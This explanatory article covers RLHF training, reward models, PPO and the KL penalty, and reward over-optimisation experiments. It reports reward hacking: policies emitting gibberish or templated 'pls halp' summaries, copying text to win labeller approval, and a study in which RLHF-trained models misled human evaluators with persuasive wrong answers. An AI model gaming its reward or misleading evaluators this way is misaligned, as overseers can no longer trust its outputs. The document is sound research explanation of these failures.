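# Reward hacking and over-optimisation of reward models in RLHF, and the use of pretraining data in PPO

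## How a language model is trained against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's preferences between its outputs. People compare responses, and a second neural network learns to predict their choices and gives each response a score. Further training then changes the language model so that its responses score higher. Developers use RLHF for qualities that most readers recognise but nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether a summary is faithful or an answer is helpful. OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the full procedure. The method became widely known through ChatGPT.

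The score only approximates human judgement, so training can raise the score while people come to like the responses less. Training can also make the model worse at tasks the score doesn't cover. The InstructGPT training objective has a separate term to counter each problem.

### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the tokens so far (words or pieces of words), it outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to make a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, as probable as possible. A model at this stage continues documents, which differs from answering people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue a sentence that asks for the American president in 2006.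 Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model, gave the right name and then added fragments about an online gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped.

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the language model is a policy: a rule that gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability, written π(y|x). For a concrete case, take a Reddit post that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, print with several competing summaries. A man of twenty asks for tips before his first date, a bicycle trip to the beach. The prompt is the post, and the task is to summarise it in fewer than 48 tokens. Here are two candidate responses, in paraphrase:

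- Summary A: he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, and asks what to bring and what to do.
- Summary B: tomorrow is his first ever date, they are cycling to the beach, and he would like tips on what to do and bring. He is a bit nervous and excited, and says thanks.

Supervised fine-tuning is the first step after pretraining. The model trains on examples of the desired behaviour, with the same next-token objective as before. Hired labellers wrote the examples for InstructGPT, while Stiennon and colleagues used summaries by the posts' own writers for the Reddit task. This step already gives a usable model, but Stiennon and colleagues point out that the objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. It also trains the model to imitate the poor examples along with the good ones.

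### A score learned from comparisons

The next step uses human judgement instead of imitation. Labellers read a prompt and several responses, then choose the best response. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) explains that they choose rather than score responses because people struggled to give consistent absolute scores.

A reward model then learns to predict the choices. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with the last layer swapped: where the original outputs probabilities for the next token, the copy outputs a single number r(x, y) for the whole response. To connect such numbers to choices, developers borrow the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, whose use here Lambert, in the online edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step. Each item has a positive strength, and the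 chance that it wins a comparison is its share of the two strengths. If the strength is e raised to the score, the chance depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(B preferred to A) = σ( r(x, B) − r(x, A) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that B is preferred is 50%. If B scores 1 higher than A, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 5 to every score changes none of these percentages, because they depend only on the gap. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shift the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations average zero.

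Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. Write y⁺ for the response the labeller preferred and y⁻ for the other one. The loss for one comparison is then:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Suppose the reward model scores response B 1 point higher than response A. If the labeller preferred B, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller preferred A, the loss is about 1.31, and the update is much larger and moves the two scores towards each other. A comparison that the model already predicts correctly and with confidence hardly changes it. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, and averaged the loss over all the pairs from each prompt.

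The loss depends on which summary the labeller chose, not on why. The labeller may have preferred B because it mentions that this is a first date. But B also ends with thanks, and if friendly endings are common among preferred summaries, the reward model can learn to reward friendliness.

### Raising the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which involves no further training. It draws n responses from the fine-tuned model and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 2 and our two summaries, it returns B.

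PPO (proximal policy optimisation) instead changes the policy itself. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a general reinforcement learning algorithm. In RLHF, a round of PPO works roughly as follows. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores the finished response. Another network, the value function, predicts the score, and the advantage is the actual outcome minus this prediction. The update then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one.

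A single update must not be too large, because the samples came from the policy as it stood before the update. PPO handles this with the ratio between the new and the old probability of each token, and maximises:

min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

The clip function cuts the ratio off at the two limits. With ε = 0.2, once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen by a fifth, raising it further does not increase the objective. But the "old" policy is reset each round to wherever the previous round ended, so clipping slows the policy's movement without preventing many small steps from carrying it far from the fine-tuned model. The recipe needs a second measure of change to limit that drift.

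### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The fixed point for this measure is the reference policy π₀, a frozen copy of the starting model, which in InstructGPT is the supervised fine-tuned one. The distance from it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π, π₀) = average over responses y drawn from π of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero if the two policies give every response the same probability and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference policy could write only our two summaries, each half the time. A policy that always wrote B would double B's probability, and the divergence would be log 2, about 0.69 nats. The divergence is asymmetric because it is averaged over the trained policy's own responses. It grows quickly when the trained policy favours responses that the reference policy would almost never give, and grows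 much less when the trained policy only drops some of the reference policy's responses.

Best-of-n also moves away from the reference policy, although no parameter changes, because choosing the top response out of n makes high-scoring responses more likely to appear. The usual formula for the distance is:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n. To derive this, let u, between 0 and 1, be a response's position when all the model's responses are ranked from lowest to highest score. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the density at u by nuⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that factor over best-of-n's own outputs gives the formula. For n = 1,000, the divergence is 6.91 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats. For n = 100, it is 3.6. Every tenfold increase in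 n adds roughly 2.3 nats, so the first few nats need few samples but later ones need very many.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, often stated as an equality, is actually an upper bound. It is nearly exact when every response is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to contain the same one twice, a condition that long free-form answers are more likely to meet than short ones. With only two possible responses, each equally likely under the reference policy, the true divergence can never exceed 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

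### The InstructGPT objective

With these pieces, the full objective that Ouyang and colleagues maximise is:

objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

E stands for an average. The first average is over training prompts x and the policy's responses y, and the second is over passages z of pretraining text. The coefficients β and γ set the strength of the last two terms.

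The reward term encourages the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. On its own, it would favour a language model that puts all its probability on the top-scoring response to each prompt, however strange.

The second term, the KL penalty, discourages the policy from moving away from the fine-tuned model. If the policy has made summary B twenty times as probable as it was under π₀, the log-ratio is about 3, and with β = 0.1 the penalty takes 0.3 off B's reward. Averaged over the policy's responses, the deduction is β times the KL divergence. The policy that maximises the average reward after the penalty gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A smaller β therefore lets the reward change the probabilities more. In the earlier example, where the reference policy splits evenly between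 A and B and B scores 1 higher, the best policy writes B 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5, and almost always at β = 0.1.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model saw in training. The second purpose matters more here because the reward model has learned from comparisons between fairly ordinary summaries, and its training doesn't determine how it will score text unlike any of them. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier given a similar reason, that the penalty keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid.

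The third term, the pretraining term, applies the pretraining objective alongside PPO to train the model to predict ordinary text well. It does not use labellers, the reward model or the reference policy. OpenAI calls training "PPO" when this term is switched off (γ = 0) and "PPO-ptx" when it is switched on. InstructGPT refers to the PPO-ptx models unless Ouyang and colleagues specify otherwise.

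This recipe dates from 2022, and practice has since changed. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert lists several 2026 recipes for training tool-using models without a KL penalty to a reference model. He connects the penalty's smaller role to the use of rewards that a program can verify, which he considers much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models.

### Two different failures

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, which training maximises in place of the gold reward. The gold reward is human judgement or, in some experiments, the score of a fixed reward model used in place of humans. Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) presents this as a case of Goodhart's law, which in its popular form holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide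 to quality once people start aiming at it.

Reward hacking is a broader term that describes a policy's behaviour, whereas over-optimisation describes a stretch of a training curve. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as obtaining reward in an effective but unintended way, through a flaw in the reward or a gap in the environment, such as a bug. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal test, under which a proxy is hackable if there are two policies that it ranks in the opposite order to the true reward. In the beach example, a policy would be hacking the reward if it learned to end every summary with increasingly warm thanks at the expense of the facts. If labellers at first liked the friendlier summaries and later found them useless while the score kept rising, the later stretch would be over-optimisation.

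Over-optimisation differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* that an over-optimised policy improves by the proxy's measure, even on new prompts. The fault is in the measure itself, so testing on more prompts of the same kind would not reveal the problem, but asking people to judge the responses would.

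Regression is a different failure, in which the model becomes worse at tasks the training prompts don't cover, such as translation or reading comprehension. Its responses to the training prompts may still be excellent, and people may prefer them. This can happen without any error in the reward model, which scores only responses to those prompts. Human ratings on the same prompts cannot show the loss, so finding it requires separate tests of the other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax", meaning performance on other tasks that the developer gives up in exchange for alignment. They worry about it partly because a high tax gives people a reason to use the unaligned model instead.

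Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to mitigate over-optimisation of the reward model, and the pretraining term to fix regressions on public language benchmarks. Beirami and colleagues treat a small KL divergence as a sign that the reference policy's abilities have largely survived, and on that view a larger β might also protect against regressions. But the InstructGPT penalty is computed only on responses to the training prompts, so a policy could stay close to the fine-tuned model on those prompts and still drift on others. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a larger β could replace the pretraining term.

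## What human judges found when the reward was pushed too far

Researchers can test for over-optimisation directly by training policies to different distances from the reference policy and asking people to judge each one's output. OpenAI published such a test in 2020, using the Reddit summaries described above. A year earlier, an overlapping team had shown what a policy writes when nothing limits that distance.

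### Training without a KL penalty

Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on two writing tasks and two summarisation tasks. One writing task was to continue an extract from a book in a positive and happy tone. For a controlled version of this task, they replaced the labellers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The reward was the classifier's log odds that the text was positive.

Without a KL penalty, the policy reached an average reward of about 8, meaning the classifier gave its text a 99.97% chance of being positive. For all three extracts printed in the paper, the policy wrote "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Adding a bonus for varied output produced different gibberish with about the same score.

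A KL penalty prevents this collapse, but choosing β doesn't fix how far the policy moves. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let β adjust itself during training:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

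new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

Suppose the target is 10 nats. If the policy is at 11 nats, e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. If the policy is at 15 nats, the clip function cuts e from 0.5 to 0.2 and β rises by 2%, the most one step allows. β falls in the same way when the policy is below the target. Doubling β takes at least 35 steps, so the penalty increases gradually.

This controller holds the distance steady, but someone has to choose the target. Ziegler and colleagues chose 10 nats for positive tone and 6 nats for a second task, vivid description. Their policies had 774 million parameters, and the reward models had learned from 5,000 human comparisons. Three labellers voted on each of 1,024 extracts per task. With these targets, they preferred the trained policy to the original GPT-2 on 88% of extracts for positive tone and 86% for description. They also preferred the positive-tone policy to one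 trained on the review classifier, on 77% of extracts.

A KL penalty keeps text fluent even when the reward is wrong, which the team discovered by accident. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, but the policy still stayed close to natural language. The team had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the policy learned to write only those, even when the extract was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training, so they noticed the problem only after the run had finished.

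### Summaries at increasing distances

A policy goes from better to worse somewhere between a modest target and no limit. Stiennon and colleagues mapped this range for summaries of Reddit posts. They optimised a series of policies, with different values of β, against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model trained on roughly 47,000 human comparisons. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those supplied by the posts' writers.

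Two curves, plotted against KL divergence, show the share of summaries that labellers preferred to the writers' own and the share that the reward model's scores predicted they would prefer. Both curves rise at first, but then the labellers' curve falls below the predicted one. At large enough KL divergences, the reward model's scores are negatively correlated with human preference, so a policy with a higher score writes summaries that people like less.

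Three of the policies trained against this reward model, with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the supervised model. The paper also includes summaries from a policy at 250 nats. Summaries were limited to 48 tokens, so that is about 5 nats per token, which means a typical token was nearly 200 times as probable under the trained policy as under the supervised one.

Most of the printed examples of over-optimised summaries follow one template. Somebody stubbornly does something despite a reasonable compromise, three question marks follow, the situation is "negatively effecting" two areas of life, and the writer swears and begs for help ("pls halp"). The summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics opens with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". For a post about a broken fridge, the policy wrote "landlord stubbornly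 postponees gettin fridge repair". Stiennon and colleagues describe these summaries as long, poor and full of idiosyncrasies, but note that they still convey the rough gist of the post. In the tone experiment, by contrast, the collapsed output had lost all connection with the prompt.

Tests of the project's final reward models suggest that some of the template came from a bias towards requests for advice. About two thirds of the posts concerned relationships, and many of those ask for advice, so a good summary often ends in a request for help. The researchers took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, whose writers are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the reference summaries. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered version higher in about 66% of cases, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so in about 25%. The reward models also favoured longer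 summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time. When the improvements made a summary longer, both figures were about 89%.

A policy can move 18 nats from its starting point and still write summaries that people like. The final policies ended 18 nats (1.3 billion parameters) and 14 nats (6.7 billion parameters) from their supervised models. Labellers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the writers' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The larger policy won about 65% of the time, even after a correction for its longer summaries. Its reward model was trained on about 17,000 further comparisons, more than 8,000 of them between summaries by policies already optimised against the earlier reward model.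 How far a policy can safely move therefore depends on the reward model, so the distance at which quality starts to fall in one project does not carry over to another.

KL distances also can't be compared directly across optimisation methods. Stiennon and colleagues tried best-of-n with n as high as 2,048. At the same average reward, labellers judged best-of-n and PPO summaries to be of similar quality, although the PPO policies had moved further by KL divergence. By the formula given earlier, 2,048 samples correspond to only 6.6 nats. Best-of-n can't get near the 250 nats at which PPO produced "pls halp", because that would take about e²⁵¹ samples.

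The best-of-n experiment also tested selecting summaries by ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping sooner than selecting by any of the three reward models, and labellers liked its best results much less. So over-optimisation can also happen with a metric that isn't learned.

### Two reward models from one set of comparisons

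Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for a similar divergence in chat assistants at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with models of up to 52 billion parameters and chose between two responses at each turn. They picked the more helpful response in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one in adversarial conversations.

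For the test, the team split these comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other only to score the policy's responses. The two scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher average scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

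A neural network scores the responses in this experiment, so the result supports a narrower conclusion than the summarisation curve. If a quirk is present in only one half of the data by chance, the reward model trained on the other half won't learn it, and the two scores will separate. But if crowdworkers tend to prefer confident answers, both halves will contain that preference, and both scores will rise as the policy becomes more confident, whether or not it is right. Human judgement could therefore have diverged from the training score well before 150,000 samples. The gap also doesn't show that responses were getting worse, since the second score can still rise, but more slowly than the first. Bai and colleagues call the gap overfitting, which is apt because fresh comparisons from the same crowdworkers are enough to reveal it.

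In the same runs, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence for much of the training, so doubling the gain required four times the divergence. Later work relies on this relationship.

The optimal policy's reweighting by e^(r/β), described earlier, gives one way to see why. Let s be the standard deviation of the scores among the reference policy's responses. When β is large compared with s, this reweighting raises the average reward by about s²/β and moves the policy by about s²/(2β²) nats. Eliminating β gives:

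gain in reward ≈ s × √(2 × KL)

The relation is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution. In that case, a policy at 2 nats has gained two standard deviations, and a policy at 8 nats has gained four. Under the same approximation, halving β should quadruple the divergence. In the summarisation runs, halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the divergence by five, from 3.8 to 19.0 nats.

The square-root relation describes only the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues later used the same square root in formulas for the gold reward.

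### When labellers approve of the wrong thing

In the summarisation curve, labellers' choices serve as the gold reward. But those choices can also differ from what the researchers wanted, and then proxy reward and human approval can both rise without quality improving.

This happened in the summarisation tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, where the policy, again GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, summarised Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Workers for Scale AI, a data-labelling company, supplied 60,000 judgements for each dataset, and the team retrained the reward model on new judgements as the policy improved. For the final evaluation, three labellers voted on each of 1,024 texts per dataset. They preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles.

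The policy's wide margin over human writers made the team suspicious. It was mostly copying whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, although it often skipped greetings and other preamble. The same labellers slightly preferred a program that copied the first three sentences of every text, choosing it over the policy on 55% of the Reddit posts and 60% of the news articles.

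Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the policy's summaries from each dataset and found that 26 and 29 made only claims that the source supported. For a model trained by supervised fine-tuning alone, the counts were 8 and 19. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Since copying is an easy way to be accurate, this explains why the policy learned to copy, but not why labellers chose copied sentences over good summaries by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers mainly checked whether the sentences appeared in the source, because that check is quick.

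Judged by the labellers' votes, the policy was not over-optimised, but it was still hacking the reward in the sense defined earlier. The team warn that testing a policy with the same people who trained it shows only that the policy fits their judgements.

Stiennon and colleagues changed the labelling process for the next project. They paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, trained new labellers on examples with feedback, answered questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have hidden. Labellers and researchers then agreed on 77% of test comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). The 6.7-billion-parameter policy copied slightly less than its supervised counterpart, at 46% against 49% by a measure of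 shared word pairs.

Better labelling probably contributed to this, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because the second project also used larger models and began reinforcement learning from a model already fine-tuned on summaries. In the first project, that starting point alone had reduced whole-sentence copying to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news, though the labellers still preferred the version that copied more.

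Summaries have no answer key, so deciding that labellers misjudged one requires another human opinion. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) instead uses questions with known answers and programming problems with automatic tests, so correctness can be checked separately from human judgement. The paper argues that a learned reward led the policy to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when its output was wrong.

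To check whether the imperfect reward was responsible, they trained again with a perfect one, which rewarded the policy only for correct answers to questions and for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the policy had no incentive to explain its answers well, and its mostly unconvincing explanations led evaluators to mark answers as "unsure".

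This is good evidence that approval can rise without correctness, and vice versa. It is weaker evidence about why the learned reward produced persuasive errors, because the perfect reward differs from the learned one both in being accurate and in ignoring explanations entirely. A third reward that checked the answer and rated the explanation would help separate these two effects. The evaluators' doubts were not unreasonable, since a correct answer with a poor explanation gives a reader little reason to accept it.

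### How far labellers and reward models agree

Even without a shared bias, people disagree about which response is better, which limits how well any reward model can predict their choices. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of labellers whose comparisons they had trained on, and 69.6% accurate for other labellers.

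A reward model that predicts labellers' choices 72.4% of the time may still have room to improve, even though two labellers agree with each other only about 73% of the time. Suppose every comparison is equally hard and each labeller has an 84% chance of picking the more popular response. Two labellers then agree when both pick it or both miss it, which happens 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%, of the time. A reward model that always picked the more popular response would be right 84% of the time. At the other extreme, labellers might be unanimous on 46% of comparisons and choose at random on the rest. They would again agree 73% of the time, but no reward model could be right more than 73% of the time. The true ceiling lies somewhere between 73% and 84%.

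Results from the summarisation project suggest that it lies above the lower one. Single labellers agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labellers did so 77% of the time. If labellers had been choosing at random on the comparisons they disagreed about, taking a majority would not have helped. Some of what looks like human noise is therefore information that a reward model could learn, but most projects collect only one label per comparison. Stiennon and colleagues did this to get through more comparisons.

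The small drop from 72.4% to 69.6% suggests that the InstructGPT reward models had not simply memorised the tastes of particular people. Labellers who had produced no training data also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. Ouyang and colleagues call that experiment preliminary and say that broader groups of users need more study.

Accuracy also declines in a way that matters for optimisation but doesn't show in the average. The table gives the agreement rates, with standard errors, that Stiennon and colleagues measured on pairs of summaries from a single model.

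| Model that wrote both summaries | Two labellers agree | Labeller and 6.7B reward model agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, supervised | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 70.8% ± 1.8 |
| 6.7B, supervised | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.1 |
| 6.7B, after RLHF | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 62.3% ± 2.1 |

Guessing between two summaries would give 50%. After RLHF, both the labellers and the reward model are closer to that level, perhaps because the remaining differences between summaries are subtler or because the summaries have become more alike. Each new comparison then provides less information, when the reward model most needs correcting.

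More judges would not remove every uncertainty. In one test by Ziegler and colleagues, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 on only 40% of Reddit posts. With 1,024 posts, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the choice of posts can't explain the 10-point shortfall from an even split. The team attribute such results to noise and name chance differences between training runs as the largest source of variation. They could not estimate this variation because repeating the runs with human labellers was too expensive.

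The same problem affects the summarisation curve, whose turning point was measured with one reward model. Locating that point precisely would require several reward models, several runs against each, and new human judgements of every resulting policy. Stiennon and colleagues report that a single reinforcement learning run at 6.7 billion parameters took about 320 GPU-days, and that their training comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time. Gao and colleagues avoided human labelling by using a fixed reward model instead.

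## Experiments that replace human judges with a fixed reward model

Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a large reward model, which they call the gold model, and treated its score as the true quality of a response. Scoring responses this way costs little, so they could repeat the experiment with many reward models and keep optimising against each one well past the point where quality starts to fall.

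### The design, step by step

The setting is that of InstructGPT, with the same kind of prompts and with GPT-3 models that had trained on the same demonstrations. The experiment runs as follows:

1. The gold model is the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which had learned from human comparisons.
2. The starting policy writes pairs of responses, and the gold model labels 100,000 pairs. The response with the higher gold score always counts as the preferred one.
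3. Proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learn from 90,000 of these labels. The remaining 10,000 serve as a test set. The proxies learn which response won, but not by how much.
4. The team optimises a policy against one proxy, with best-of-n or PPO, and records the average proxy and gold scores as the policy moves away from its starting point.

Afterwards, they shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. They set the KL penalty to zero in every PPO run except those that tested the penalty.

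The labels are less noisy than human ones because the gold model is always consistent. The team also tried drawing labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but this made the results noisier. They left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which performed little better than chance.

### Two formulas for the gold reward

Gao and colleagues take up the square-root relation found by Bai and colleagues and measure distance as d = √KL. Two formulas describe the average gold reward at distance d:

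best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the formula to measured scores and differ between the two methods and between reward models. This β is not the KL coefficient β in the InstructGPT objective. The PPO runs used to fit the second formula had no KL penalty.

For best-of-n, the gold reward αd − βd² has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the KL divergence is α²/(4β²) and the gold reward is α²/(4β). The gold reward returns to its starting value at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak.

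For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). At that distance the bracket in the formula equals β, so the gold reward is βd. After the peak, the gold reward declines more gradually than for best-of-n and returns to its starting value only at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

For example, if best-of-n has α = 1 and β = 0.25 (invented values), the curve peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which is reached at n of about 147. The table shows the same curve from small to very large n.

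| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0.00 |

Ten samples give 83% of the best possible gain. Going from 147 to 1,000 samples takes nearly seven times as much computation and makes the chosen responses slightly worse.

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different shapes on their data, not from theory, so a good fit is only weak evidence for them. There is stronger evidence for the best-of-n formula, which they chose when their data stopped at n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they then sampled up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the formula predicted the new gold scores well. They also fitted the reinforcement learning formula to the early part of each curve and compared it with the rest, but this was a weaker test because they had seen such data before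 choosing the formula.

The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the starting point, because its slope grows without limit there. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the new formula extrapolated substantially worse.

Neither formula fits the proxy reward well. For best-of-n, the proxy reward bends slightly below a straight line in d, and for both methods the fitted curves were too low at large distances. In ordinary training, the proxy reward is the only score a developer sees at every step. The developer can't use the formulas to locate the peak in gold reward from that score alone, because finding α and β requires some gold-reward measurements.

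### Larger reward models and more comparisons

To test the effect of reward model size, the team kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons. Optimising against larger proxies produced higher gold rewards, which then fell more slowly. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every size, and only β fell as the reward model grew. By the peak formula, a smaller β moves the peak further out and, as long as α is larger than β, makes it higher.

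More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. A reward model that always predicts 50% has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave an average loss of 0.686, and going over them four times reduced it only to 0.684. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The reward models were therefore limited by the number of different comparisons rather than the number of training steps, and the gold reward after optimisation showed the same pattern.

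Above the threshold, larger reward models generally improved faster with more data, but they did not need much less data than small ones to reach it. Gao and colleagues say that this last result contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be specific to their set-up. They also found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a rule for the best gold reward that a given number of comparisons can support, which the theory section discusses.

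The size of the policy mattered less than the team had expected. They compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, and then against a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. Both policies reached their peak gold reward at almost the same divergence, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's faults sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. A comparison of only two sizes could easily miss a trend that appears over a wider range.

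### What the KL penalty did

As in the summarisation project, PPO moved further from the initial policy than best-of-n for the same gain. Without a KL penalty, PPO's divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while that of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO therefore needs far more divergence to reach its peak and to decline from it. The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. PPO at first needs a larger rise in proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but it then peaks at a higher gold reward.

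A policy can also drift in ways that affect neither reward, such as preferring one of two equally good phrasings, and this still increases the divergence. A small, targeted change can raise the reward a lot while adding little divergence.

The KL penalty limits the policy's divergence, but Gao and colleagues found no sign that it also leads to better responses at a given divergence. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies with several penalty strengths against a reward model of the same size and plotted the gold reward against divergence. At any given divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without a penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so its effect on gold reward was like stopping training early.

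At the same divergence, a policy trained with the penalty had a higher proxy reward than one trained without it, but no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was larger. A developer who judged the penalty by the proxy reward would think it had helped.

A penalty that holds the policy near a chosen distance from its starting point still has some value, because it needs less supervision than stopping training by hand at the right step. Gao and colleagues also warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the training settings that they mostly left at default values. Even in their runs without a penalty, PPO limited how far the policy moved in each update. They observed less over-optimisation with this indirect limit than with an explicit penalty and could not explain the difference.

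### A formula for repeated rounds of labelling

If the reward model becomes unreliable as the policy moves away, a developer can collect new comparisons of the policy's current responses, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, so k rounds of length d/k cover a total distance d. The second assumption comes from the PPO runs. If divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, its square root, d, grows in proportion to the number of steps.

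Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k rounds together give:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Compared with a single round over the same distance, k rounds add βd log k to the gold reward. At the distance where a single round peaks, its gold reward is βd, so k rounds multiply that reward by 1 + log k. Four rounds would give about 2.4 times the single-round result, and ten rounds about 3.3 times. More rounds don't change the α term, so relabelling doesn't remove any loss that already shows in α.

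The formula can't hold for large k, because it assumes that every round starts with as much room for improvement as the first. If each of the k rounds ran to its own peak, the total gold reward would be k times the single-round peak, which grows without limit as k increases. Very short rounds also fall in the region near zero where the formula is known to fail. Gao and colleagues derived the result for repeated rounds without running any, so it is an estimate for later experiments to check.

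### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

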